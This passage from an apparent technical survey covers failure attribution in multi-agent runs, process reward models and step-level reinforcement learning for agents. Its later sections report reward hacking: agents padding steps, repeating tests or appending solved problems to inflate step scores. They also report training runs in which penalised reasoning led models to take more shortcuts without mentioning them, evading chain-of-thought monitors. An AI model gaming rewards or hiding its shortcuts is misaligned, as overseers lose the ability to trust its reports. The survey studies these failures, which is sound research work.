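Much of the research on multi-agent failures uses Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They define a run's decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, provided every later action was also correct.

Which step counts as the error depends on the definition, as an invented run shows. An agent has to report an average delivery time. At step 2 it installs the wrong software library, which it replaces at step 3. At step 5 it writes in its plan that the times are in hours, although the file it has just read gives minutes. At step 9 it calculates the average as if the times were in hours, and at step 12 it submits the wrong number.

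Wang and colleagues would choose step 5, because they look for the earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure. An annotator looking for the action that produced the wrong number might choose step 9. Taken literally, Zhang and colleagues' definition points to step 2, since correct behaviour from then on would also have avoided the later mistakes. In practice, their annotators picked the mistake they considered most serious. Under Rahman and colleagues' definition, step 2 counts only if the wrong library led away from every route to a solution.

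The same differences appear in real runs. Wang and colleagues compared the error origins they identified with the human labels in 88 Who&When runs. The two matched in 40 runs. The origin was earlier than the label in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. It was later in the other 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and then failed for a different reason.

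Some runs have no single right label under any definition. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. Nine of the 14 contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In five, more than one agent shared the blame, and in seven they saw no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. They also found that different corrections could each rescue the same failed run.

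Annotators can also disagree about what the agent should have done. One may expect it to search the web first, while another accepts a solution that starts with code. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert annotators chose different steps in up to about 60% of cases.

Sometimes no agent made the final error. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from a hand-built system had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The blocked requests came from the agent that directs the others, but the human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25.

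Annotators agree more on whether a run contains an error than on where it is. In a small pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which covers physics reasoning rather than agents, pairwise agreement was 0.86 on whether an error existed and 0.43 on the exact step. Agreement is also harder to reach on longer runs. Qi and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120.

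Language models also disagree about which step caused a failure. In *ReCast* (2026), three models each chose the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed in 51% of runs, and no two agreed in 26%.

Zhao and colleagues report much higher agreement on the three times they annotate, with a kappa of at least 0.94. But both annotators started from the same draft by Claude, and the weighted kappa they used gives partial credit for near misses. The result shows that two people can apply the scheme consistently with a shared draft, but not that they would have found the same steps without one.

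### Errors in runs that succeed

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs also contained an error, so treating every error as a sign of failure would produce many false alarms. On their data, a detector that found every error and predicted failure whenever there was one would flag all 1,184 failed runs and about 433 of the 610 successful ones. Its alarms would be correct 73% of the time, compared with 66% for predicting that every run will fail.

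The rule is far worse for a more reliable agent. If 90% of runs succeed and 71% of those still contain an error, only about 14% of the alarms would be correct. The false alarms come from the rule, because the detector in this example never misjudges an error.

Fewer solved runs contain a mistake under a stricter definition of error. Rahman and colleagues, who studied the same benchmark as Zhao and colleagues and used some of the same data, found a mistake in only 23% of solved terminal runs. They exclude slips that leave a route to the solution open, while Zhao and colleagues count errors that the agent soon corrects. In software engineering, however, 44% of solved runs contain a mistake even under the stricter definition.

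Most errors in failed runs don't cause the failure. Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, or between seven and eight per run on average. Each run had one critical error. Of the rest, the agents later repaired 61.9%, and 31.4% persisted to the end. The other 6.6%, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used, remained but had no effect.

Right after an error occurs, the agent has not had a chance to fix it, so an online detector has to estimate whether the agent will do so without help.

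## How process reward models score the steps of an agent

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a run, usually from 0 to 1, based on the task and the steps so far. Most PRMs are language models trained further to do this. Developers use the scores to choose between possible next actions, rank finished runs, train agents and detect problems during a run.

A process reward model's score of 0.3 can mean either that the latest step is probably wrong or that the run will probably fail. The difference seldom matters in mathematics, where these models began, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. It matters much more for agents, which repair many of their mistakes and also take sensible steps in runs that can no longer succeed.

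### Human labels for mathematical steps

Both meanings go back to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which trained two reward models on primary-school word problems. For the outcome model, every step of a solution was labelled by whether the final answer was right, so the score after each step estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. For the process model, human annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and steps from there on as incorrect, so the score estimated the chance that everything so far was right. The annotators reviewed 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

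The two models were about equally good at choosing among 96 attempts at a problem. The chosen answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome model and 14.1% with the process model. When the answer was right, the reasoning contained a mistake in 4.4% of cases with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model, a gap much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The outcome model's scores matched the human step labels better than they matched the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset. Its arithmetic problems are short, so a wrong step is likely to lead to a wrong answer.

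The case for step labels became stronger with harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems and released them as PRM800K. Annotators labeled a step positive if it was correct and advanced the solution, neutral if it was correct but did not advance it, and negative otherwise, stopping at the first negative step. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

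The resulting PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 attempts at each. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where only the labels differed.

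### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels on this scale are expensive. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with repeated sampling. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, they had a language model finish the solution N times from that step and counted the successes:

value of a step = successful continuations / N

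This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one made from random samples. *Math-Shepherd* calls it the soft label. The paper also uses a hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

The invented delivery-time run from the discussion of conflicting labels shows how this works for an agent. Suppose a developer restores the run to its state after each of five steps and lets the agent finish it eight times from each point.

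| Step | What the agent did | Successful continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Installed the wrong library | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | Replaced the library | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 5 | Took minutes for hours | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9 | Calculated the average in hours | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 12 | Submitted the wrong number | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label falls furthest at step 5, where the agent made the mistake that mattered. Choosing the wrong library lowers it only slightly, because the agent nearly always replaces that library later. The hard label stays at 1 until the agent submits the wrong number, because one continuation that happens to reach the right answer is enough to keep it at 1.

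Sampling more continuations makes the hard label worse at catching bad steps that some continuations recover from. If 10% of the continuations from a bad step succeed, the chance that it gets a hard label of 1 is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. *Math-Shepherd* reports this effect on 160 steps labelled by hand, where the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more.

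Soft labels are noisy when N is small. With eight continuations, the estimate for a step whose true value is 0.5 has a standard error of 0.18. The rise from 0.75 to 0.88 in the table could easily be chance, but the fall to 0.25 probably isn't. The researchers found that PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well, and they used hard labels because these were simpler to train on.

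The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. A larger model gave better labels, and a model that had not been trained on the questions gave much worse ones. A step's value therefore depends on the model as well as the step, and a stronger agent may easily recover from a step that would cause a weaker one to fail.

A PRM trained on these labels got 44.5% of competition problems right when choosing among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model and 39.4% for a majority vote. It also did better than a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, but those labels were for solutions by GPT-4 and the test used other models, which gave the automatic labels an advantage. When a small PRM judged the solutions of a much larger model, it did worse than a majority vote. A small monitor for a strong agent could have the same problem.

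### From step scores to a score for the run

To rank whole runs, a developer has to turn many step scores into one. The choice of rule can change which run wins, as three invented runs show:

- Run A has ten steps, each with a score of 0.95.
- Run B has three steps, with scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95.
- Run C has four steps, with scores of 0.90, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.97.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | Winner |
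|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of all scores | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.16 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | C |

The right rule for combining the scores depends on what they estimate. If each score is the chance that its step is correct given that the earlier steps were, the product is the chance that the whole run is free of mistakes. This is the p^H calculation with a different p at each step, and it penalises long runs in the same way. If each score is instead the chance of eventual success, multiplying them counts the same doubt many times. The last score is the natural choice in that case, because it is based on the most evidence and a run like C can still score well despite its bad second step.

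Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, but using the lowest score did almost as well, at 77.6% compared with 78.2%. *Math-Shepherd* uses the lowest score, as does *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains a PRM only on whether each step follows logically from the ones before it. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores scientific problem-solving with tools by adding the step scores and subtracting a penalty for each step, since a plain sum would reward an agent for taking more steps.

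An example from *Math-Shepherd* shows why step scores can be better than a single score for the whole solution. In a Hungarian exam question about an arithmetic sequence, one solution gave the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. The PRM's score dropped from 0.99 to 0.53 at that step and later to 0.38. An outcome model gave this solution 0.84 and a correct one 0.73, so it would have chosen the wrong answer.

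### Correct steps and promising runs

A model can continue an algebra solution from any line by reading the text so far, because the solution changes nothing outside the text. But an agent's steps may have edited files, changed a database or logged in to a website. To sample continuations from step 15, a developer has to restore all of that before each one. This may be impossible if the environment includes real people or live services. In the run with the renamed chat account, eight continuations could have sent eight more messages to the wrong colleague.

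Sampling also takes more compute as runs get longer. If the continuations end at around the same point as the original run, labelling every step of a 35-step run with eight continuations each takes about 4,760 extra steps, and that number grows with the square of the run's length.

*Sci-PRM* shows that the method can work when the tools are easy to reset. Its agents search the web and run scientific code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can do no damage. A step fails if its code crashes or its search returns nothing. Otherwise, it counts as correct only if a large enough share of sampled continuations reaches the known answer. This threshold avoids the hard label's vulnerability to lucky continuations. But a search that finds nothing is still labeled a failure, even though agents often learn something from an empty result.

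Exploration is a more general difficulty in scoring steps. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website, then uses the back button to return. The click was a poor choice, but it did no harm. There may also be several good routes to the goal, so an action that differs from a known solution isn't necessarily wrong.

The correctness of an agent's action and its expected success are separate quantities, and either can be high while the other is low. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that correctness has to be estimated from eventual outcomes.

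| | Run likely to succeed | Run likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct step** | Reading the right file | Writing a good web page in the wrong folder |
| **Wrong step** | Installing a library that the agent soon replaces | Taking minutes for hours |

People can judge whether a step was reasonable given the evidence the agent had at the time, as Rahman and colleagues' annotators did. Sampled continuations measure only how likely the run is to succeed after that step, so they give a high value to a forbidden shortcut if the final test doesn't detect it.

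Scoring correctness and scoring expected success cause different false alarms. A detector that scores correctness will flag the wrong library even if the run later succeeds, and most successful runs on Terminal-Bench contained some kind of error. A detector that scores expected success can ignore the library, but it will give a low score at the first step of a hard task, before anything has gone wrong. The score will also stay low after an error ruins a run, so a developer has to look at how much it changed from one step to the next to find the step that caused the failure.

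### AgentPRM's promise and progress

Xi and colleagues built this change into the training of their PRM. They call the two parts promise and progress. Promise is the expected final reward if the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ and then continues as usual. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, calls this the Q-value:

Qₜ = expected final reward, given sₜ and aₜ

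Progress is the advantage, which compares the chosen action with the average of the actions the agent might have taken in the same state. If V(sₜ) is that average value, then

Aₜ = Qₜ − V(sₜ)

Xi and colleagues assume that reward comes only at the end and that each action has a fixed result. The value of a state is then the same as the promise of the action that led to it, so progress is simply the change in promise:

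Aₜ = Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁

The PRM outputs a single score Mₜ for each step. Its training penalises errors in the score and errors in the change between scores:

loss = average of ½(Mₜ − Qₜ)² + β · average of [(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁)]²

The weight β was 1 in the experiments. The second term adds no new information about the run, since the changes are calculated from the Q-values. But it penalizes some errors more than others, which matters for finding mistakes. Suppose the true promise falls at step 3, and two models' estimates are each off by 0.1 at every step.

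| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True promise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Step 3 |
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Step 3 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Step 2 |

The first term of the loss is the same for both models. The second term is zero for model A, whose scores are all too high by the same amount, and positive for model B, whose scores would lead a developer to blame the wrong step.

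Xi and colleagues also wanted to avoid sampling continuations from every step. They used temporal-difference learning, which builds the target for each step from the model's own scores for later steps and the final result. The target is

Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where δₜ = rₜ + γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁ is the discounted change in score at step t plus any reward received there. The factor γ discounts later scores, and λ, which was 0.95, controls how far the final result reaches back. Without discounting (γ = 1), a step ten steps before the end takes about 60% of its target from the final result and the rest from the scores in between. The last step's target is the result itself. This needs only complete runs from the start, so nobody has to restore a half-finished environment to make the labels.

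They tested the PRM in a simulated online shop (WebShop), a grid world (BabyAI) and a crafting game (TextCraft). At each step, a search kept the eight most promising partial runs and tried eight next actions from each. The table gives the results for an agent based on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The value model in the third row predicts success at each step but has no progress term.

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
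|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with an outcome model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a value model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains over the value model are large in two of the three environments. Labels from sampled continuations required 1.9 times as many tokens (the units of text a model produces) on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. They also gave slightly worse results, 70.5 on WebShop and 88.3 on BabyAI. Each environment had at most 100 test tasks, so a difference of five or six points could be due to chance.

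The environments are also much simpler than a terminal. WebShop runs had at most six rounds and the others at most 20, while the annotated Terminal-Bench runs averaged about 35 steps. The search needs an environment that can branch into many copies, though the labelling doesn't. The formula for progress depends on each action having a fixed result. If a website happens to be down, promise falls and the step is scored as bad, even though the agent chose well.

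### A right action against a plausible wrong one

Better search results show that a PRM is useful but don't measure how often it judges a step correctly. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 984 cases. Each case gives the history of a run, descriptions of the available tools and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. Random guessing would pick the correct action 50% of the time.

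Some of the wrong actions come from letting a model choose the next action partway through a known good run. If its choice differs from the known action, the pair becomes a candidate. Other wrong actions come from complete runs that failed, in which a language model located the first mistake and proposed a correction. Three language models then checked the candidates, and people reviewed some of the disputed ones. In a sample of 100 checked cases, people agreed with the result 96% of the time.

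In one case, an agent has to copy files into a backup folder. The wrong action is a copy command with full file paths, which would work in an ordinary terminal. This tool accepts only names in the current folder, so the correct action is to change folder first. A judge who considers only whether the agent has understood the request would miss the error.

The benchmark covers 17 models, and the table shows a selection. The tasks come from the existing tool-use benchmarks BFCL, GTA, ToolTalk and ToolSandbox.

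| Model | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

PRMs for mathematics score close to chance on tool calls, so skill at checking algebra doesn't carry over. ToolPRM-GRPO, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning on similar cases, has the best average. Its lead comes entirely from BFCL, one of the two sources of its training cases. On the other three sources, it averages 76%, compared with about 85% for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Training also improved its scores on GTA and ToolTalk, which were not in its training data, so some of what it learned is general.

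In the BFCL column, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 do worse than guessing, although both were among the three models that checked the labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, or the wrong actions may share a pattern that a model can learn only by training on them. Either explanation would make the 86.4% less impressive.

When various models chose the best of eight runs on GTA and BFCL, those with higher overall benchmark scores brought larger gains, and those scoring below 50% often made the results worse. But detecting errors in a live run is harder than choosing the better of two actions, because the detector has to judge a single action with no alternative to compare it with, and that action may be correct.

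### Telling exploration from error

In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model has to judge every step of a run, not just one pair of actions. The benchmark contains 1,000 runs by five agents on 200 tasks, which include web research, tool use and customer service. People labelled all 8,509 steps:

- **+1** for a step that is correct and advances the task
- **0** for a reasonable step with little effect, such as trying a valid web address that turns out to be down
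- **−1** for a step that is wrong or harmful, including repeating a failed action without changing anything

After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Creating a good web page in the wrong folder would therefore get −1. Under this rule, a label depends less on whether the step itself is correct and more on whether an earlier error still affects the run.

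Two annotators labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They saw suggestions from three language models, which could have raised their agreement. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps, so any such effect was probably modest.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models. The table's second column gives the share of runs in which a model found the first step labeled −1, or correctly reported that there was none.

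| Model | Steps labelled correctly | First error correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

The step scores look better than they are because most steps are correct. Based on the benchmark's published averages, a program that labelled every step +1 would be right about 63% of the time. GPT-5.2 is only eight percentage points more accurate, and several of the smaller models are less accurate. These models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones may do better.

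Finding the first error is harder than labelling steps, especially in long runs. On the longest quarter of runs, the models' first-error scores fell by 11 to 22 points and their step scores by 4 to 13. Most of these runs are still short compared with a day's work by a current agent.

Neutral steps were the hardest to score correctly. The strongest models tended to give +1 too freely, often to steps that people had marked 0. Fan and colleagues explain that it often becomes clear only later whether such a step was useful, for example when the agent uses or abandons a document it found. A third search for the same fact might be thoroughness (+1), harmless repetition (0) or a sign that the agent is stuck (−1), even if the command is identical in all three cases.

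*PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for models that search documents before answering, found a similar pattern when it compared its own labels with a stronger model's judgements. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added anything new and useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, so the 0.12 figure is rough.

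The models in *AgentProcessBench* also had the advantage of seeing the complete run, including whatever the search eventually led to, although they were instructed to judge each step on the information available at the time. A PRM that scores the search during the run has to do so before there is any result.

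## Training agents on step-level scores

Developers also use step scores to train agents by reinforcement learning, so that fewer mistakes enter a run in the first place.

### One verdict for many steps

*GraphHCA* (2026) gives the standard formula for this kind of training:

∇J = average over runs of Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

J is the expected reward, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model takes action aₜ in state sₜ. ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Aₜ is the advantage of step t. Training makes the action more probable if Aₜ is positive and less probable if it is negative.

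The formula needs an advantage for every step, but an outcome reward is one number for the whole run. Working out how much each step contributed to that number is the credit-assignment problem. A common method called GRPO sidesteps it. GRPO runs the agent several times on the same task and gives every step of run i the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

R is the outcome reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group of runs. In a failed run, this discourages the good steps along with the bad ones. Over thousands of runs, these errors partly cancel out because useful actions are more common in successful runs. Outcome rewards alone can therefore train an agent, but they use the runs inefficiently. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group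 in which every run passes or every run fails teaches the agent nothing, since all the advantages are zero.

### Two runs with the same outcome

Suppose an agent makes two attempts at the delivery-time task. In run A, it reads the file, checks the units and calculates. Run B is the same except that the agent guesses the units. The guess happens to be right, so both runs get an outcome reward of 1. A PRM gives the guess a score of 0 and every other step a score of 1.

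The table shows the advantages of the three steps in each run under four methods.

| Method | Run A: read, check, calculate | Run B: read, guess, calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Step scores added to the run's total | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Step scores added up from each step onwards | +1, +1, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| Separate step-level advantage | +0.45, +0.45, +0.45 | +0.45, −2.24, +0.45 |

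Adding the scores to the total gives run A 4 points and run B 3, so training discourages every step in run B, including reading the file. If each step is credited only with the rewards from that point on, training no longer discourages the calculation, but it still discourages reading the file.

The last row uses the formula that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, propose:

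A(aₜ) = A_run + α · A_step

A_run is the GRPO advantage. A_step is likewise the step's score minus the mean of all the step scores in the group, divided by their standard deviation. The weight α is 1 here and in the paper's experiments. Only this method distinguishes the guess from the other steps.

On the simulated online shop WebShop, Liu and colleagues measured 76.6% success with outcome rewards only, 81.3% when they merged the step rewards into the outcome reward, and 89.1% when they computed separate advantages for step and outcome rewards. Each figure comes from a single training run.

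When a step is compared with every other step in the group, some kinds of step may score lower simply because they are harder. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares steps only within the same stage of the work, such as finding a bug or testing a fix.

Step-level credit can also be too noisy to trust when it is based on how runs turned out after an action, because those outcomes partly reflect later actions and luck. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives step-level credit less weight when most of the variation in results comes from what happened after the action. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the balance between run-level and step-level credit separately for each decision, based on how improbable the model's response was.

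### Four sources of step-level feedback

In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human labels. Liu and colleagues derived step rewards from outcomes, and Xu and colleagues checked intermediate results against recorded evidence. In *STeCa*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on runs corrected at the first faulty step.

| Step-level feedback | Test | Before training | Baseline training | With step-level feedback |
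|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained PRM | Android apps | 32.8% | 37.0% | 40.5% |
| Rewards derived from outcomes | WebShop | 21.5% | 77.4% | 86.5% |
| Rewards derived from outcomes | Box-pushing puzzle | 14.1% | 86.3% | 91.7% |
| Checks on intermediate results | HotpotQA questions | 46.8% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Corrected runs | Simulated household tasks | – | 63.3% | 70.9% |

The baseline is training on outcome rewards, except in the last row, where it is imitation of expert runs. The studies used different models and tasks, so the sizes of the gains can't be used to rank the methods. On WebShop and the puzzle, where the gains from training were largest, most of the improvement came from the outcome reward.

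**A trained PRM.** Chen and colleagues' PRM judges whether an agent's action on a phone screen is correct. People labelled the 52,000 steps it learned from. The reward for each step is

rₜ = w₁ · PRM score + w₂ · format score

where the format score checks that the agent wrote its action properly. The training method, PPO, uses a value model to predict the reward still to come. It then calculates each step's advantage with the same kind of temporal-difference sum that AgentPRM uses for its training targets. A good value model would remove much of the misplaced blame in the third row of the earlier table, because it would expect the same future from both readings of the file.

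The test has 116 tasks, so the lead over outcome rewards is four tasks, which could be due to chance. Half of the labelled steps came from the same environment as the test. The same PRM raised success to 37.9% without further training of the agent, by choosing among several proposed actions at each step.

**Rewards derived from outcomes.** Liu and colleagues needed no step labels. They trained a second model on pairs of runs, one better and one worse, to make the better run more probable and the worse one less probable. The reward for an action compares its probability under this model with its probability under the agent before the update:

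rₜ = β · log [π_PRM(aₜ) / π_old(aₜ)]

With a β of 0.05, an action twice as probable under the PRM gets a reward of about 0.035, and one half as probable gets about −0.035. The training pairs constrain only the sum of these rewards over a run, so the PRM has to learn from patterns across many pairs which steps deserve credit.

The gains over outcome rewards held on average across three training runs. The lead over GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken in identical states, was only 2.4 points on WebShop, where results varied by several points between runs. The paper also reports improvements of "14%" and "48%" in simulated conversations, but these are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or increases of about 2% and 7%.

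**Checks on intermediate results.** In Xu and colleagues' method, programs check particular claims in a run, such as whether a quoted passage appears in the source or whether an arithmetic equality holds. The checks don't use the final answer. Training combines the two rewards only afterwards:

rₜ = w · (outcome reward, at the last step only) + (1 − w) · (check score for step t)

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the agent scored 60.2% when programs judged its steps and 58.3% when a language model did. Using the language model worked slightly better on visual mathematics, where the programs could not tell whether the agent had understood the picture.

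The researchers also trained an agent on process rewards alone, using the dataset's annotations of which evidence was relevant. It reached 47.3%, barely above the untrained model's 46.8%. Adding the outcome reward raised this to 61.4%. Finding the right evidence apparently did not teach the agent to answer the question. The runs were short, so the relative value of the two rewards might differ in longer ones.

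**Corrected runs.** *STeCa* has the agent try its own action at each point in an expert run. It estimates the action's value from five sampled continuations and flags the action if that value is lower than the value of the expert's previous action. GPT-4o then writes a short reflection that leads from the wrong action to the expert's, and the expert's remaining steps complete the run. STeCa reached 70.9%, compared with 68.6% for the best earlier method tested, using a Llama 2 model that is now very old.

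Estimating an action's value from only five continuations is noisy. If two actions each have a true value of 0.5, the second will look worse than the first 38% of the time. This probably does limited harm, because a false alarm only makes the agent imitate the expert at that step. The training formula also replaces the wrong action with the corrected one, so the agent learns what to do at that point but gets little practice in recovering from a mistake that has already changed its environment.

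### How agents exploit step scores

Training favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps with the task. If every approved step earns 1 point and the points add up, an agent can earn 10 points by reading the same file ten times. If the scores are averaged instead, an agent can raise its average by splitting correct steps into smaller ones. A run with three correct steps and one wrong one scores 75%, but splitting each correct step into four raises that to 12 out of 13, or 92%.

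*ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of padding in models trained on mathematics. Under another reward formula, the models instead put the entire solution into one step, which scored 1 out of 1. In the worst case, they appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The reward model gave it full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero.

Agents have more room for padding because they can repeat real commands. *Lean4AgenticRL* gives the example of a judge that expects repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. An agent can satisfy this judge by running the same test several times without changing anything. Language models that score steps are vulnerable to this, since the strongest ones Fan and colleagues tested already gave neutral steps too much credit.

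One warning sign is a process reward that rises while the outcome reward falls. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this pattern in a model that was trained to write critiques and learned to repeat the same one many times. Judged by the process reward alone, the model would have appeared to improve steadily.

Several designs reduce the reward for padding. Xu and colleagues cap the total check score at 1 per run. *Lean4AgenticRL* scores each stage +1 or −1, weights that score by 0.5 in successful runs and 0.2 in failed ones, and adds it to an outcome reward of +1 or −1. Steps in successful runs then earn 1.5 or 0.5, and steps in failed runs earn −0.8 or −1.2, so high stage scores can't lift a failed run above a successful one. A separate check on tool calls looks for repeated or empty commands and can only subtract, lowering a flagged step's reward to −1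 or less even if the run succeeds. The method uses the stage scores only when none of the runs in a group pass or at least 75% do, because outcome rewards are less informative in those cases.

Another option is to reward each step for the change in expected success, which Xi and colleagues call progress. A filler step doesn't change expected success, so it earns no reward. The changes over a run add up to the final expected success minus the starting one, however many steps the agent takes. If the real outcome is used as the final value, padding can't raise the total. An agent can still gain by getting a flawed outcome test to accept bad work.

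### When the reward reaches the written reasoning

A monitor can read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Only some step rewards apply to this text. Chen and colleagues' PRM scores the action on the screen, and Xu and colleagues' checks exclude reasoning that has no bearing on the claim being tested. Liu and colleagues treat reasoning and action as one unit, so their reward changes both.

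*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high reward without doing the task properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

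| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious language would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run that did not contribute to any production model. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end, though it could hide more of them with longer training.

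Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and this was at least the company's second such incident.

Rewarding the reasoning doesn't always do harm. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure was light. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Harm occurs when the reward for reasoning conflicts with the reward for outcomes, meaning that reasoning that scores well can't describe what the model must do to get a high outcome reward. For example, a penalty for mentioning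 a cheat conflicts with a test that rewards cheating, but a rule that all reasoning must be in capital letters doesn't, because the model can still describe the cheat. In the paper's experiments, on hidden flaws in code and on tracking coin flips, reasoning became hard to monitor only when the rewards conflicted.

By this account, rewarding sound reasoning is safe if sound reasoning is also the way to pass the final test. The same PRM can therefore help on a task with a thorough test and do harm on one where an agent can pass by cheating. Developers often don't know which kind of task they have until an agent finds a way to cheat.

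### One signal for training and monitoring

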